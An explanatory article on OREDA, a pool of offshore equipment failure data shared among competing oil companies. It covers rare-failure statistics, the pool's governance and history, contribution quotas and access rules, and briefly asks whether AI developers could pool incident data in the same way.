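# OREDA and Other Failure-Data Pools Among Competing Firms, and Whether AI Developers Could Build One

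## Why companies pool failure data

Companies pool failure data mainly because the failures that matter most usually happen too rarely for one company to estimate their frequency from its own records. A data pool is a database to which several independent firms contribute records under agreed rules. In OREDA (Offshore and Onshore Reliability Data), competing oil and gas companies combine their records of equipment failures. According to OREDA's own history, a group of oil companies agreed to run it in 1983, at first to gather data on safety equipment. Chemical manufacturers, wind-farm operators, banks and airlines have pools of their own.

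### Counting rare failures

An engineer on an offshore platform may have to state how often a shutdown valve fails. The valve stays open for months at a time and must close in an emergency, such as a gas leak. If it sticks open, nobody finds out until the next test or emergency. Reliability engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure.

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, which is the amount of operation in which failures could have occurred. For valves, exposure is the number of valves multiplied by the hours each has been in service; for an airline, it might be the number of flights. Engineers estimate the rate by dividing the number of recorded failures by the exposure.

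Suppose the platform has five years of records on 20 shutdown valves. At 8,760 hours a year, that is 20 × 5 × 8,760 = 876,000 valve-hours. If the true rate, which the engineer doesn't know, is one failure per million hours, the expected number of failures is 0.876. If failures also occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.876), or about 42%. An engineer who then divided zero failures by 876,000 hours would conclude that the valves never fail. About one in six platforms with identical valves would see exactly two failures in five years and put the rate at 2.3 per million hours, more than double the true rate.

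A record with no failures still limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be. The chance of seeing no failures falls as the true rate rises, and it reaches 5% when the rate multiplied by the exposure equals about 3. The approximate 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore 3 divided by the exposure. For the 20 valves, that gives 3.4 failures per million hours. Surgeons use the same rule with patients in place of hours. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives the maximum risk as 3/n after n operations without a given complication, provided n is above 30. The paper was written for surgeons who reported no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 such operations and no deaths still cannot rule out a death rate of about 3%.

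Real plants have the same difficulty. *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (Hauge and Lundteigen, 2008) describes a case with 35 blowdown valves, which open in an emergency to release pressure from process equipment. In three years, or about 920,000 valve-hours, the valves had one dangerous undetected failure. That is a rate of 1.1 failures per million hours, but the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.056 to 5.2, so the top of the range is about ninety times the bottom.

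Hauge and Lundteigen also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a plant can rely on its own experience when the product of its accumulated hours and number of failures exceeds about 3 million. A plant with 500 smoke detectors collects more than 4 million detector-hours a year and can pass that mark almost at once. The 35 blowdown valves would need nearly ten years if they had no second failure. Logic solvers, the controllers that read the sensors and trigger the valves, may have few or no failures in a plant's lifetime. Other companies' records are most useful for this kind of equipment, which plants have in small numbers and which seldom fails.

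### What a risk model does with the number

The engineer needs the failure rate as an input to a quantitative risk model. The model combines such inputs along chains of events and calculates how often each chain should end in an accident.

A simplified calculation shows how the risk of an unstopped gas leak depends on the valve's failure rate. If the crew tests each valve once a year, a valve that sticks will stay stuck for about half a year on average before anyone notices. The chance that it is stuck at a given moment is therefore roughly the failure rate multiplied by half the test interval. At one failure per million hours, that is 0.44%, or about 1 in 230. If the valve is needed to stop a gas leak once every ten years, it will fail to do so about once in 2,300 years on average. At 3.4 failures per million hours, a rate that five years without a failure cannot rule out, it will fail to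 do so about once in 670 years.

That difference can change a design. The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into safety integrity levels, or SILs, according to how likely they are to fail when called on. For functions that emergencies call on only rarely, SIL 2 requires an average probability of failure below 1 in 100, while SIL 1 allows anything below 1 in 10. Judged on its own, the valve would fall within SIL 2 at the lower rate and only within SIL 1 at the higher one. (The real calculation covers the sensor and the controller as well.)

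Operators still use the assumed failure rate after the platform starts up. Hauge and Lundteigen describe how a plant turns it into a yearly target. For 98 emergency shutdown valves with an assumed 2.9 dangerous undetected failures per million hours, they set a maximum of two failures a year. Staff who find more should look for the cause and consider testing more often, and if they find fewer, they may in some cases test less. An assumed rate that is too high would make a bad batch of valves look normal.

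A new platform has no operating record from which to calculate a failure rate, but analysts still need a rate for the risk model. They start from a prior, the probability distribution they give to a risk parameter before they add data from the system under study. For a failure rate, the prior describes how believable each possible value is. A narrow prior expresses confidence and takes more evidence to shift than a wide one. For the 35 blowdown valves, Hauge and Lundteigen combined the design assumption of 2.9 failures per million hours with the single failure on record and arrived at 1.6. When a plant has had no failures, they always keep the design rate in the calculation. The later edition, SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023), still includes methods for updating failure rates in this way.

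A company can get a prior for a valve's failure rate from the manufacturer, from an experienced engineer's judgement, or from what happened to similar valves on other platforms. The manufacturer's figure comes from tests that may not resemble ten years in salt air, and most of the other platforms belong to competitors.

### The bargain between competitors

If ten companies, each with the record described above of 20 valves over five years, pooled their data, the exposure would rise to 8.76 million valve-hours. At the true rate of one failure per million hours, the chance of seeing no failures drops from 42% for one company to about 1 in 6,000 for the pool. If the pool contains nine failures, about the expected number, the estimate is 1.0 per million hours, with a 90% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8. One company would need 50 years to collect that much data alone.

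The arithmetic assumes that the valves are alike, but they differ in make, in the fluid they carry and in how well crews maintain them. Hauge and Lundteigen therefore prefer a plant's own data where there is enough of it. Pooled data gives good estimates for valves in general and less certain ones for the valves on a particular platform. Those estimates are still a large improvement for an engineer with no failures on record.

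A company can have reasons to pool failure data even if it doesn't care about its rivals' safety. An older description of OREDA, from when it had seven sponsoring companies, gives competition as a reason to take part. Oil companies work in a "very competitive environment", and reliability data can help them cut maintenance and life-cycle costs. At that time, OREDA reported records from 278 installations, covering 17,000 equipment units and 39,000 failures. OREDA says companies now use the data for safety and safety integrity level (SIL) studies, and to plan maintenance crews and spare parts.

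Similar motives lie behind the PDS data handbook, a Norwegian collection of failure rates for safety equipment. *New handbook* (Hauge, 2021) presents it as a source for engineers who have to verify safety integrity level (SIL) requirements and for maintenance staff who want to compare their own equipment with typical industry values. The oil company Equinor contributed a large amount of data and recommends the handbook for its own reliability calculations. Although this account comes from an announcement meant to sell the book, Equinor has a clear reason to contribute, since the published rates then reflect equipment it runs. For the handbook, equipment experts and operating staff went through some thirty thousand maintenance notifications and work orders by hand.

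Companies often organise such work as a joint industry project, which several companies fund and steer together and a contractor usually runs from day to day. DNV, a risk-management firm that runs many of these projects, says on its page *Joint industry projects* that they are often too complex or too costly for one party. Finding partners who will pay is also difficult. DNV's *Collaboration to improve safety* (2015) reports 130 ideas for joint projects in oil and gas that year, 60 of which the firm planned to test on the market.

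Some pools collect near misses as well as failures. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a gas leak that meets no spark or two aircraft that pass too close to each other. Near misses are useful when data is scarce because they tend to be far more common than accidents. They are harder to count, though, because they leave no damage behind and are recorded only if someone who saw them decides to report them. A drop in reports may therefore mean that operations have become safer or that people have stopped reporting.

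Despite these gains, each company has reasons to keep its records private. A firm whose pumps break down twice as often as everyone else's may be embarrassed to let partners, insurers or regulators know. Shared records could also help competitors learn which compressor to avoid without paying for the breakdowns themselves. And a record can become evidence in a lawsuit. If a company classifies a stuck valve as critical and a similar valve fails in a fatal fire two years later, a lawyer will ask what the company did in between.

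The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, states these fears plainly in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It argues that information sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It adds that if taking part in a sharing forum can trigger a duty to report to a regulator, firms will rationally limit what they share. It generally prefers voluntary channels for near misses. That preference is unsurprising, since the association speaks for companies that would have to do the reporting, but its point about incentives still holds.

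OREDA's rules suggest that oil companies have had similar worries. According to OREDA, the shared database is anonymised, and a member's contractors may have to sign a confidentiality agreement before they see it. Oil companies have an advantage because they buy much of their equipment from outside suppliers, so a poor failure rate reflects on the supplier as well as the operator. Few customers consider equipment reliability when choosing whose oil to buy, which also helps. This advantage is limited, because a badly maintained valve will fail more often whoever made it.

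Some members also benefit more than others. A company that contributes a tenth of the records gets access to ten times as many as it had, which shrinks its confidence interval to roughly a third of its former width. A company that contributes half of them only doubles its sample and narrows the interval by about 30%, while sharing the most information. The largest firms, whose records the pool needs most, therefore have the weakest statistical reason to join. Small firms are tempted to use the results and contribute nothing.

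AI developers now face the same question, because the failures that worry them most may be too rare for any one developer to measure. The agreement the Forum's members signed in March 2025 covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but not counts of failures per unit of exposure.

Whatever the industry, the same questions help to explain how a pool deals with these conflicting interests:

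- Who governs it? The members pay and will want control, but a member that handled everyone's submissions would see its rivals' failures.
- What do members owe? If the answer is nothing, the sensible course for each firm is to read and not to write.
- Who sees what? A pool can show its users full records, records without company names, or only averages. More detail makes the data more useful and the contributors easier to recognise.
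- How does anyone check the records? A company that writes up half of its stuck valves looks twice as reliable as it is, and it pulls down the pooled rate that everyone else puts into their models.
- What are the numbers good for? Some pools support a failure rate. Others hold thousands of reports without any measure of exposure, and those can show how things go wrong but not how often.
- Why did the pool last, or why did it not? Rare failures take years to accumulate, so members who give up early have paid most of the cost for little of the benefit.

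## How OREDA was founded, governed and kept going

OREDA began in 1981 as a regulator's project, and oil companies took it over in 1983. They have renewed it for a new phase about every two to four years since, and the fifteenth phase runs from January 2024 to December 2026. The members have changed the outside organisation that manages the pool three times and have turned OREDA from a joint industry project into a company. Several of the largest oil companies have left.

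### From the regulator to the oil companies

In the early 1980s oil companies were making more use of risk analyses, so the lack of failure data for offshore equipment was becoming a practical problem. Analysts had to borrow failure rates from onshore petroleum plants or other industries. Leroy (1986), in *Status of the OREDA Project*, wrote that no authenticated source of failure information existed for offshore installations before 1985. Leroy worked for the French oil company Total, now TotalEnergies, which is still a member of OREDA.

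The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, which then regulated safety on Norway's offshore fields, started the project to collect data on safety equipment. After the companies took over in 1983, the project grew to cover the operation of offshore production facilities in general, according to OREDA's history.

These two steps explain why accounts of the founding disagree. The directorate started the project in 1981 and the companies took charge in 1983, so both dates are defensible. Clavé (2017), a reliability specialist at Total and then deputy chair of OREDA's steering committee, gave 1983 in *Offshore & Onshore Reliability Data (OREDA) Collection*. As chair, Clavé (2022) gave 1981 in *Offshore & onshore REliability DAta (OREDA®)*. The trade magazine Offshore (2020) dates the OREDA handbook to 1981, but that is when the project began, and the first handbook came out in 1984. The idea is slightly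 older than the project. Leroy's references include a paper on a reliability data bank for offshore installations that Alfsen, Gjerstad and Moss gave at a conference in Bradford in April 1980.

Eight oil companies produced the first handbook from failure and repair records they already had, according to *OREDA* (Gjerstad, 1985). The book covered about 150 items, many of them unique to offshore drilling and production. For each item, one table described the equipment and its operating conditions, and a second analysed its failures against time in service. Using existing records let the companies publish something useful before they had set up any new way of collecting data.

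The old files had limits, though. In the second phase, from 1985 to 1988, seven companies narrowed the collection to equipment critical to production to improve data quality. They also wrote a data collection guideline and commissioned software to store and analyse the records.

### Phases and handbooks

OREDA's phases now usually last three years. At the start of each phase, the members and the project manager decide which equipment to cover. A company therefore commits to a known programme for a limited time.

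OREDA's list of phases includes a one-year entry for 1993, when its ten members tested methods of analysis and carried out a cost-benefit study. They also began to promote their way of recording failures as an international standard. OREDA still had ten members when Phase IV began in 1994, so the study evidently did not lead many to leave.

The members published handbooks in 1984, 1992, 1997, 2002, 2009 and 2015, which gave outsiders selected failure rates but not access to the database. By the fifth edition, the handbooks had sold in more than 50 countries. *Reliability Databases* (Akhmedjanov, 2001) lists the third edition at 3,000 Norwegian kroner, then about $330. The two-volume sixth edition ran to more than 800 pages and cost 6,000 kroner.

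Some of the data in a handbook could be ten or more years old when the handbook was published. In the phases that supplied the 2009 edition, members concentrated on subsea equipment, which sits on the seabed, and collected less data on topside equipment, which stands on the platform. To get a reasonable sample, the editors reused topside data from the 2002 edition. OREDA's breakdown of the contents shows that all 131 compressors and all 88 gas turbines in the 2009 edition came from data collected between 1993 and 1999. Only 52 of the 212 pumps were new to the handbook.

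The handbook has had no seventh edition. In 2020 the members launched OREDA@Cloud, an online service that sells outsiders access to part of the data. OREDA's *Standards & publications* now describes the service as the handbook's replacement.

### Who runs the pool

Each member company appoints one representative and one deputy to the steering committee, which makes the main decisions. The committee used to meet twice a year, but by December 2022, Clavé reported, it met monthly by video and twice a year in person. The representatives elect a chair, and at least the last two chairs have come from TotalEnergies.

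Work groups deal with technical questions. In 2017 OREDA had three, covering subsea equipment, methods, and downstream equipment such as that in refineries, and each met twice a year. The 2022 organisation chart shows only the subsea and methods groups, along with a plan to restart the downstream group. Today a Petrobras employee leads the subsea group and an Equinor employee leads the methods group.

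The members leave daily work to an outside organisation that serves as project manager. It plans the data collection, checks members' submissions and loads accepted records into the shared database, so no member has to hand its raw records to a competitor for checking. It also manages the budget, contracts and meetings.

DNV managed OREDA's first two phases, and the Norwegian research institute SINTEF managed the next seven. DNV returned for Phase X in 2009 and stayed until the end of 2023, when OPRAL Ltd took over. A separate contractor builds the software under the project manager's direction. *Offshore & onshore reliability data (OREDA®) collection* (Eisinger and Clavé, 2018) names the contractor as SATODEV, a French firm.

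During its second spell, DNV managed the pool, distributed the handbook and owned Veracity, the online marketplace where outsiders buy subscriptions to OREDA@Cloud. In *Accessibility and Efficiency for Oil and Gas Industry Reliability Data*, an announcement published by Ocean News, the head of DNV's oil and gas business called the company an "independent, neutral partner" to the industry. DNV is neutral in the way the members need most, because it does not compete with them to produce oil. But it had a commercial interest in OREDA's success, and it sells risk services to the same industry.

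### A company without shareholders

OREDA is now a UK company limited by guarantee. It was incorporated on 24 November 2023, about five weeks before Phase XV began, according to *Company Overview for OREDA (15306943)* on the UK's public register, Companies House. Such a company has no shares. Its members promise to pay a fixed sum, often as little as £1, if it closes with debts.

The articles of association set out the company's functions, structure and rules. UK companies file their articles with Companies House, where anyone can read them. The register also shows that OREDA may omit "Limited" from its name. UK law allows this only if a company's articles forbid dividends, commit its income to its stated purposes, and require any remaining assets to go to a similar body or a charity if the company closes. An oil company that leaves OREDA therefore has no stake to sell.

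The directors are employees of the member companies. They set the strategy and carry the legal responsibility, but delegate most of the operational work to the project manager. OREDA still has a steering committee and working groups alongside the board.

OREDA describes the new structure but gives no reason for it. One likely advantage is that a company can sign contracts and own software in its own name while members join and leave. That would have been especially useful in late 2023, when a new project manager was about to take over from DNV.

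The company itself is tiny. CorpSignals' *Oreda*, a profile for salespeople based on company filings, lists six directors and current assets of £4,036. According to the profile, OREDA shares its registered address in Covent Garden, London, with more than 110,000 other companies. CorpSignals warns that it rounds its figures, but if the asset figure is roughly right, OREDA has almost no cash in reserve and depends on each year's income.

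That income comes from membership fees and outsiders' subscriptions, and it pays for hosting and maintaining the database, improving the software and employing the project manager. OREDA's *Offshore & onshore reliability data* lists the 2026 price for a single outside user as £305 a year for either topside or subsea data, or £505 for both. A hundred users paying for both would bring in about £50,000 a year, before the marketplace takes any share. OREDA calls the members' annual fee "nominal" and gives no figure. Existing members must agree unanimously on what a new member pays, which normally includes a late fee for access to data already collected.

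These payments leave out what is probably a larger cost, the time that members' own staff spend collecting and preparing records.

### Who left and who stayed

OREDA had eight members in its first phase, peaked at ten or eleven in the late 1990s, and was down to seven by 2018. The companies involved also changed. Akhmedjanov's 2001 list names BP Amoco, Chevron, TotalFinaElf, Eni, ExxonMobil, Norsk Hydro, Phillips, Statoil and Shell. The title page of the sixth handbook, OREDA (2015), also names nine companies, three of which are not on the 2001 list.

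| Date of list | Members | Gone since the previous list | New since the previous list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9 | – | – |
| 2015 | 9 | Chevron, ExxonMobil, Norsk Hydro | Gassco, GDF Suez, Petrobras |
| March 2017 | 8 | ConocoPhillips | none |
| May 2018 | 7 | Shell | none |
| December 2022 | 7 | Engie | Modec |
| 2026 | 5 or 6 | Modec, possibly Eni | none |

Some of the changes are only changes of name. Phillips became part of ConocoPhillips, GDF Suez became Engie, and Statoil became Equinor. The number of members in 2026 is uncertain because OREDA's pages differ. The list of participants includes representatives of bp, Equinor, Gassco, Petrobras and TotalEnergies, and one at Eni's offices near Milan, but the page describing the new UK company names five people, none of them from Eni. If Eni has left, OREDA has fewer members than in any earlier phase.

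None of the lists includes reasons for departures. Mergers explain part of the decline. By 2001, BP had absorbed Amoco, and Total had combined with Fina and Elf. Norsk Hydro's oil business merged with Statoil in 2007. A merger leaves the pool with one fewer company paying fees, but it doesn't necessarily remove any equipment from the pool, since the new company still owns the platforms.

The other departures are harder to dismiss. In 2001 the members included the five largest Western oil companies with private shareholders: BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil, Shell and Total (now TotalEnergies). Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell have since left. Their departures fit the argument that the largest firms gain least from pooling, but that can't be the whole explanation, since BP, TotalEnergies and Equinor are also very large and have stayed throughout.

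The newer members are different kinds of companies. Gassco operates Norway's gas pipelines, Petrobras is Brazil's state-controlled oil company, and Modec builds and runs floating production vessels. Gassco and Petrobras started as associated members before becoming full members.

### How fast the database grew

OREDA and the trade press have given the size of the database at several dates. The counts of failure and maintenance records run as follows:

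| Date | Installations | Equipment units | Failure records | Maintenance records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, undated | 278 | 17,000 | 39,000 | 73,000 |
| May 2019 | 292 | 18,000 | 41,000 | 77,000 |
| October 2020 | almost 300 | 18,000 | 43,000 | 80,000 |

The 2019 figures come from Hydrocarbon Engineering's announcement *OREDA, SATODEV and DNV GL collaborate over reliability data*, and the 2020 figures come from Offshore. The number of failure records rose by about 5% in the 17 months between the two sets of figures.

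The amount of equipment grew more slowly. According to Clavé's two sets of slides, the topside database covered about 18,000 units in March 2017 and 18,500 in December 2022, a rise of 3% in nearly six years. Subsea equipment grew by 20% over the same period, from about 2,500 units to 3,000. The topside database then grew faster, and the data from Phase XIV took it past 20,500 units at 330 installations. It held about 40,500 failure records, fewer than the 2020 total, perhaps because that total included subsea failures.

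These figures are rounded, and they are a poor guide to how much the data can support, because a count of compressors does not show how long they were observed. For subsea fields, the undated description and the 2020 article both give a rough total of more than 2,000 years of combined operation. The 2019 announcement also reports close to 3,000 failures among 55,000 subsea components, so most of those components had no recorded failure after almost four decades of pooling.

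### Why it has lasted

Most public explanations of OREDA's survival come from people who help to run it. In 2018, Eisinger, then the project manager, and Clavé, then the chair, gave their reasons for using the data. They said that the industry widely recognises it, that it makes analyses more credible, and that there are "no real good alternatives". They added that a company's own data would often be better but rarely exists.

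The last two points are plausible for many kinds of equipment, but they go too far for safety equipment, because engineers can also use the PDS data handbook. An engineer who needs a failure rate for a safety study could also buy OREDA's handbook, and can now subscribe online, without the employer contributing any records. The need for numbers explains why people use OREDA's data, but not why companies pay to be members.

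Total's behaviour is better evidence on that question. In 2014 the company risked losing its OREDA membership and its access to the data from Phases XI and XII. Statoil had supplied a Phase XI data set on Total's behalf, and to remain a member Total had to both repay Statoil in data and provide its own set for Phase XII. Total's managers gave their staff two years to build a data set worth at least six years of contributions, and the staff collected twelve years' worth.

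Clavé listed Total's reasons for doing this work. OREDA was its main source of data for studies of safety systems and of production availability, the share of time that a plant can produce as planned. Members could search the full database and compare their own equipment with everyone else's. They could also use OREDA's software for their internal records and talk regularly to reliability experts at other large oil companies. Most of these benefits were not available from the handbook. Clavé was an officer of OREDA and had an interest in presenting it well, but Total did put two years of work into remaining a member.

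The case also shows one advantage of a small pool. One member covered for another and later received data in return. Such arrangements, like unanimous decisions, are easier among eight companies whose representatives meet regularly than among a hundred that hardly know each other.

The directorate's push explains OREDA's start much better than its survival. The directorate gave up control after about two years, and none of the later milestones in OREDA's history involves it. Safety rules may still help OREDA indirectly by creating demand for failure rates.

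Short phases probably also helped. They let a company join without promising to stay for decades, and they gave members regular chances to change the programme. They also made it easier to leave. Shell was on the member list in March 2017, during Phase XII, but was off it by May 2018, a few months into Phase XIII. The timing suggests that Shell finished one phase and chose not to begin the next, although its reasons may have had nothing to do with the phases.

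OREDA has always had an outside manager, so we can't tell from its history how it would have fared without one. But the pool did not depend on any particular manager. Membership rose from seven to ten when SINTEF replaced DNV, and stayed at about nine when DNV came back. The latest handover is harder to judge because at least one member left around that time.

Members also point to their influence on international standards. OREDA's guidelines became the starting point for ISO 14224, the standard for recording reliability and maintenance data in the oil and gas industry, and many of the national delegates who wrote it were also OREDA representatives. Companies that help to write a standard can keep it close to their existing practice. But the first edition appeared in 1999, 18 years after OREDA began, so the standard can't explain how OREDA kept going in its early decades. The standard didn't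 make membership easy either. Clavé reported that Total found its requirements for describing equipment and analysing failures difficult to meet.

Each member also pays more when membership is small, because hosting, software and a project manager cost much the same however many companies share the bill. OREDA itself says that individual costs fall as membership grows. When a company leaves, the pool also loses a source of new records, so the remaining members get less for their fees.

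## What OREDA members must contribute and who may see the data

Each OREDA member company must pay an annual fee and deliver a minimum amount of data from its own equipment, which must also meet a minimum standard of quality. In return, its staff can search everything the other members have delivered. Equipment suppliers and paying subscribers can see only part of the database, and handbook readers see only tables of results.

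### What a member owes

*Offshore & onshore REliability DAta (OREDA®)* (Clavé, 2022) describes this exchange as OREDA's "main principle". Every year, each member company provides a certain amount of data from its own assets, and OREDA anonymises the data and adds it to the common database. OREDA's public pages don't give the amount.

A company that wants to join OREDA must first describe its operations and available reliability data to the project manager, which checks whether the data would suit the database. A safety consultancy that operates no platforms could not meet OREDA's conditions for company members, however much money it had.

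A newcomer also owes a late fee for the data, software and other results that earlier members produced. The fee normally consists of both data and money, on top of the yearly fees. According to OREDA's *Offshore & onshore reliability data*, the cost of membership depends on when a company joins and how much it will contribute.

Without a late fee, a company would spend the least by letting others collect records for decades and then joining for the price of a single year. Charging part of the fee in data also gives the pool records it could not get from cash alone. But a high late fee could put off new members when a pool has only five or six companies and needs more. The members set the fee, so they can lower it for a company they particularly want.

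Members can collect the data with their own staff or hire specialist contractors. Some have written software that transfers records to OREDA directly from their maintenance management systems, where staff log faults and repairs. Once the software works, contributing another year's data should take fairly little work. Companies without it have to search their files and fill in forms.

### Which equipment counts

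The company members choose the equipment classes for a new phase and specify details such as the power range. OREDA says they also take into account requests from database users and from three associate members that work with it on subsea equipment.

A list of equipment classes does not make members' contributions comparable. If the quota were just a number of items, members would be tempted to send the ones that were easiest to describe. A platform may have hundreds of smoke detectors and only a few gas turbines, and a turbine takes far more work to document.

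OREDA values members' contributions with a "value model", which it defines at the start of each data collection phase (Clavé, 2017, *Offshore & onshore reliability data (OREDA) collection*). The model marks some types of equipment as "high value-added". OREDA has not published how the scoring works, but Clavé measured Total's contribution in years of commitment, so the members evidently have a way to convert data on turbines and subsea equipment into a common unit.

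A scoring system like this lets members encourage each other to contribute particular data without requiring it. If they all need better data on subsea pumps, they can give those pumps a higher value and expect to receive more records. They will contribute little new data on equipment that few of them care about, even if an outside engineer needs that data for a safety study.

### How Total paid its debt

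Total had to supply two data sets in Phase XII, from 2015 to 2017, or leave OREDA, because Statoil had covered for it in Phase XI. Total's managers asked for six years' worth of data, which matches two three-year phases, one to make up for Statoil's help and one for Total's own contribution.

Total's team limited the work to a few types of equipment so that it had fewer people to deal with. It chose those that scored well in the value model and used existing reporting tools where it could. It also worked with the subsidiaries that were best at maintenance, monitoring and reporting, and asked everyone involved to commit to a roadmap that managers had already approved.

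The team chose 36 topside gas turbines and the 14 centrifugal compressors and 22 alternators they drove. It also chose about 100 subsea trees, the valve assemblies that sit on seabed wells and control the flow. The records covered four years on average.

Staff filled in one Excel template for each item. The turbines, driven machines and trees add up to about 172 items, which agrees with the roughly 170 files that Clavé reported. Between March and August 2016, a trainee wrote a program to convert the Excel files into a single file in OREDA's format.

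The roadmap allowed 72 working days in 2015, paid for from the research budget, and the same again in 2016. It also allowed about €20,000, still to be confirmed, for visits to subsidiaries. The cost for 2017 was unknown. Seventy-two days is about a third of one person's working year, which is little for a company of Total's size, but the figure may leave out the time subsidiary staff needed to find the records.

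The result was equivalent to 12 years of commitment, which gives a rough idea of the size of the quota. About 172 items observed for four years make 690 equipment-years, or about 57 for each year of membership. That is equivalent to 14 items followed for four years. The value model probably weights a turbine and a subsea tree differently, so another mix of equipment would give a different figure.

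The figure of 12 years may also have been Total's own count. Clavé presented it in March 2017, but under the roadmap the subsea data was not due in OREDA's format until the third quarter of that year, so the project manager may not have checked all the data by March.

Even so, the threat of exclusion seems to have worked. It gave Clavé's team a deadline and a reason to ask managers for time and money. Clavé also described the exercise as the first step towards a permanent internal reliability database at Total. He warned that the templates would not be enough for that database, because they suited only a small number of equipment types. Staff also had to analyse every failure, including minor ones that had not stopped the equipment.

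Total's choice of subsidiaries suggests a weakness in the quota. A member that must meet a standard of volume and quality will naturally choose the sites with the best data, and those sites may not be typical of its equipment. Well-maintained turbines probably fail less often than average, which would lower the pooled failure rate, but careful reporting catches more of the failures that do happen, which would raise it. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

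### Who can see what

OREDA has several levels of access, and users who contribute more generally see more.

| User | What they can see | What they give |
|---|---|---|
| Company member | The full database, with every search filter | Data and an annual fee |
| Member's contractor | Up to the full database, for that member's work only | A signed confidentiality agreement |
| Associate member | Part of the data, with more filters than a subscriber has | Co-operation on data and equipment |
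| OREDA@Cloud subscriber | Part of the data, from recent phases | A subscription fee |
| Handbook reader | Tables of selected results | The price of the book |

Oil companies often hire consultants to do their safety studies, so the consultants need access to the data. A consultant working for Equinor can search the full database if Equinor arranges it, but may not use that access for another client.

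Associate members are typically equipment manufacturers. In *Associate members*, OREDA promises them feedback on how their products perform in service compared with industry-standard equipment. A manufacturer may otherwise hear little except complaints about a valve it has sold. They also get OREDA's internal guideline for describing equipment, software for collecting and analysing data, and direct contact with the oil companies' representatives. The oil companies hope to get more reliable equipment in return.

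Ocean News named four subsea suppliers with formal co-operation agreements: Aker Solutions, FMC Technologies, GE and OneSubsea. These firms compete, so each would want to see its rivals' failures and hide its own. OREDA says it will work out detailed procedures with each associate member for using its software and data. The planned joint activities include setting minimum performance standards for buying equipment. Suppliers know a lot about what is achievable, but they have an interest in standards their own products can meet.

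When OREDA@Cloud opened to outsiders, Clavé said in the announcement by DNV GL (now DNV) that users could filter and analyse data previously held in the printed handbook. Subscribers can therefore select the equipment most like their own instead of relying on the handbook editors' groupings. But they wait longer than members for new data. Data from Phase XIII, which ended in 2020, reached subscribers in 2024.

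Handbook readers have the oldest data. Lavoisier's bookseller listing for the *OREDA Handbook 2015 Volume I and II (6th Ed.)* gives the project period for the latest edition as 2000 to 2009, so even its newest data is now about 17 years old. An engineer can still use it for a type of valve that has hardly changed since then, but it doesn't cover newer designs.

### What anonymisation hides

OREDA removes the contributor's identity from records before releasing them to the shared database, but keeps the manufacturer's name. A member can therefore learn that a certain make of compressor breaks down often without learning which company owned the compressors. This suits the oil companies because they can share the information they need when buying equipment without any of them being identified as having a poor maintenance record.

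The central record contains much more detail than a failure rate. In an older description, OREDA says the data are recorded by owner and installation. Each item's entry gives its technical description, manufacturer and operating conditions. Each failure has a date, cause, effect and failure mode (how the equipment failed). Repairs are linked to the failures that made them necessary.

The project manager presumably has to know who sent each record in order to check whether members have met their quotas and to ask about doubtful entries. Anonymity therefore protects members from each other, but they have to trust the project manager not to reveal their names.

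With five or six members, that protection is fairly weak. Each company can recognise its own records, so any other recent record must come from one of the other four or five. An experienced engineer who sees an unusual turbine, its operating conditions and the date of a major breakdown may be able to guess the owner. Removing more detail would make the owner harder to identify, but members would also have more trouble finding equipment similar to their own.

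### What happens when access ends

A company could try to join OREDA, copy the data and leave. To prevent this, OREDA requires anyone who loses access to the database to wait ten years before using or referring to data extracted from it.

A company whose access ended in December 2026 could not use an OREDA failure rate in a new safety study until December 2036, even if it had extracted the rate while it was a member. By then the equipment might have changed, and the rate would probably be much less useful. The ten-year rule therefore discourages companies from taking other members' work and leaving early, and the late fee makes it expensive to join late for the same purpose.

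The rule could also cause trouble for studies a company has already finished, because OREDA's short public statement of the rule makes no exception for completed work. Operators revise safety studies as their platforms change, and a former member would have to replace every OREDA rate when it revised a study. If a partner or regulator asked where an old number came from, the company might not be free to refer to the data.

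The rule is probably hard to enforce. OREDA would have to notice that a former member was still using its data, and a failure rate copied into a spreadsheet looks like any other number. Copies have also been easy to keep, because users downloaded the database to their own computers. In December 2022 Clavé warned that ordinary laptops would soon struggle to download and handle the database, and said OREDA planned to replace the desktop application with a web application the following month. He said the change would make access faster and updates simpler. It should also make it easier to block former users, but it would not recover data they had already extracted.

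### Numbers that outsiders cannot check

Restricted access gives companies a reason to contribute. If anyone could download the full database, an oil company could use everyone else's data without paying to collect its own. Total's two years of work are good evidence that access matters to at least some members. But it wasn't enough to keep Shell and other large companies, which left even though they would lose full access.

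Restricted access disadvantages people who have to rely on safety studies without seeing the records behind them, who may include platform workers, researchers and residents near an onshore plant. A study may cite OREDA for a failure rate, but a reader without full access cannot count the failures behind that rate or check whether the equipment in the records resembles the equipment in the study.

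The choice of search filters makes this problem more serious. Suppose the database holds 12 relevant valve failures in 10 million valve-hours, a rate of 1.2 per million hours. An analyst then keeps only valves from one manufacturer that handle clean gas, and finds two failures in 4 million hours, or 0.5 per million. The narrower selection may be the right one because its valves are more like the valve in the study, but it also makes that valve look more than twice as reliable. An outsider who sees only the final rate cannot tell whether the analyst had a good engineering reason for the filters or tried several and kept the most convenient result.

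For a few hundred pounds a year, a researcher can subscribe to OREDA@Cloud, run a similar search and see whether the rate looks reasonable. But subscribers get fewer filters and only part of the data, so a different answer would not prove the study wrong.

The members reply that they check the data themselves. OREDA's *Standards & publications* describes the handbook data as "quality-assured through member review". Each member also checks its records before sending them, and the project manager checks them again. OREDA adds that researchers cite its data widely, and takes this as a sign that they accept it as neutral and high-quality.

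Member review is better evidence of the data's quality than the citations are. The companies use the data for their own platforms, so each has a reason to object if another sends careless records. They also know the equipment better than most outside reviewers would. The citations show that people find the data useful, but most researchers who cite a handbook have never seen the records behind it.

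Members are also less likely than an outside reviewer to catch errors that suit all of them. A low failure rate can help any operator show that a design is safe enough or justify testing valves less often, while an outside reviewer would have less to gain from it. There is still no reason to assume that members want the rates to be wrong, because they would suffer if their equipment failed more than they expected.

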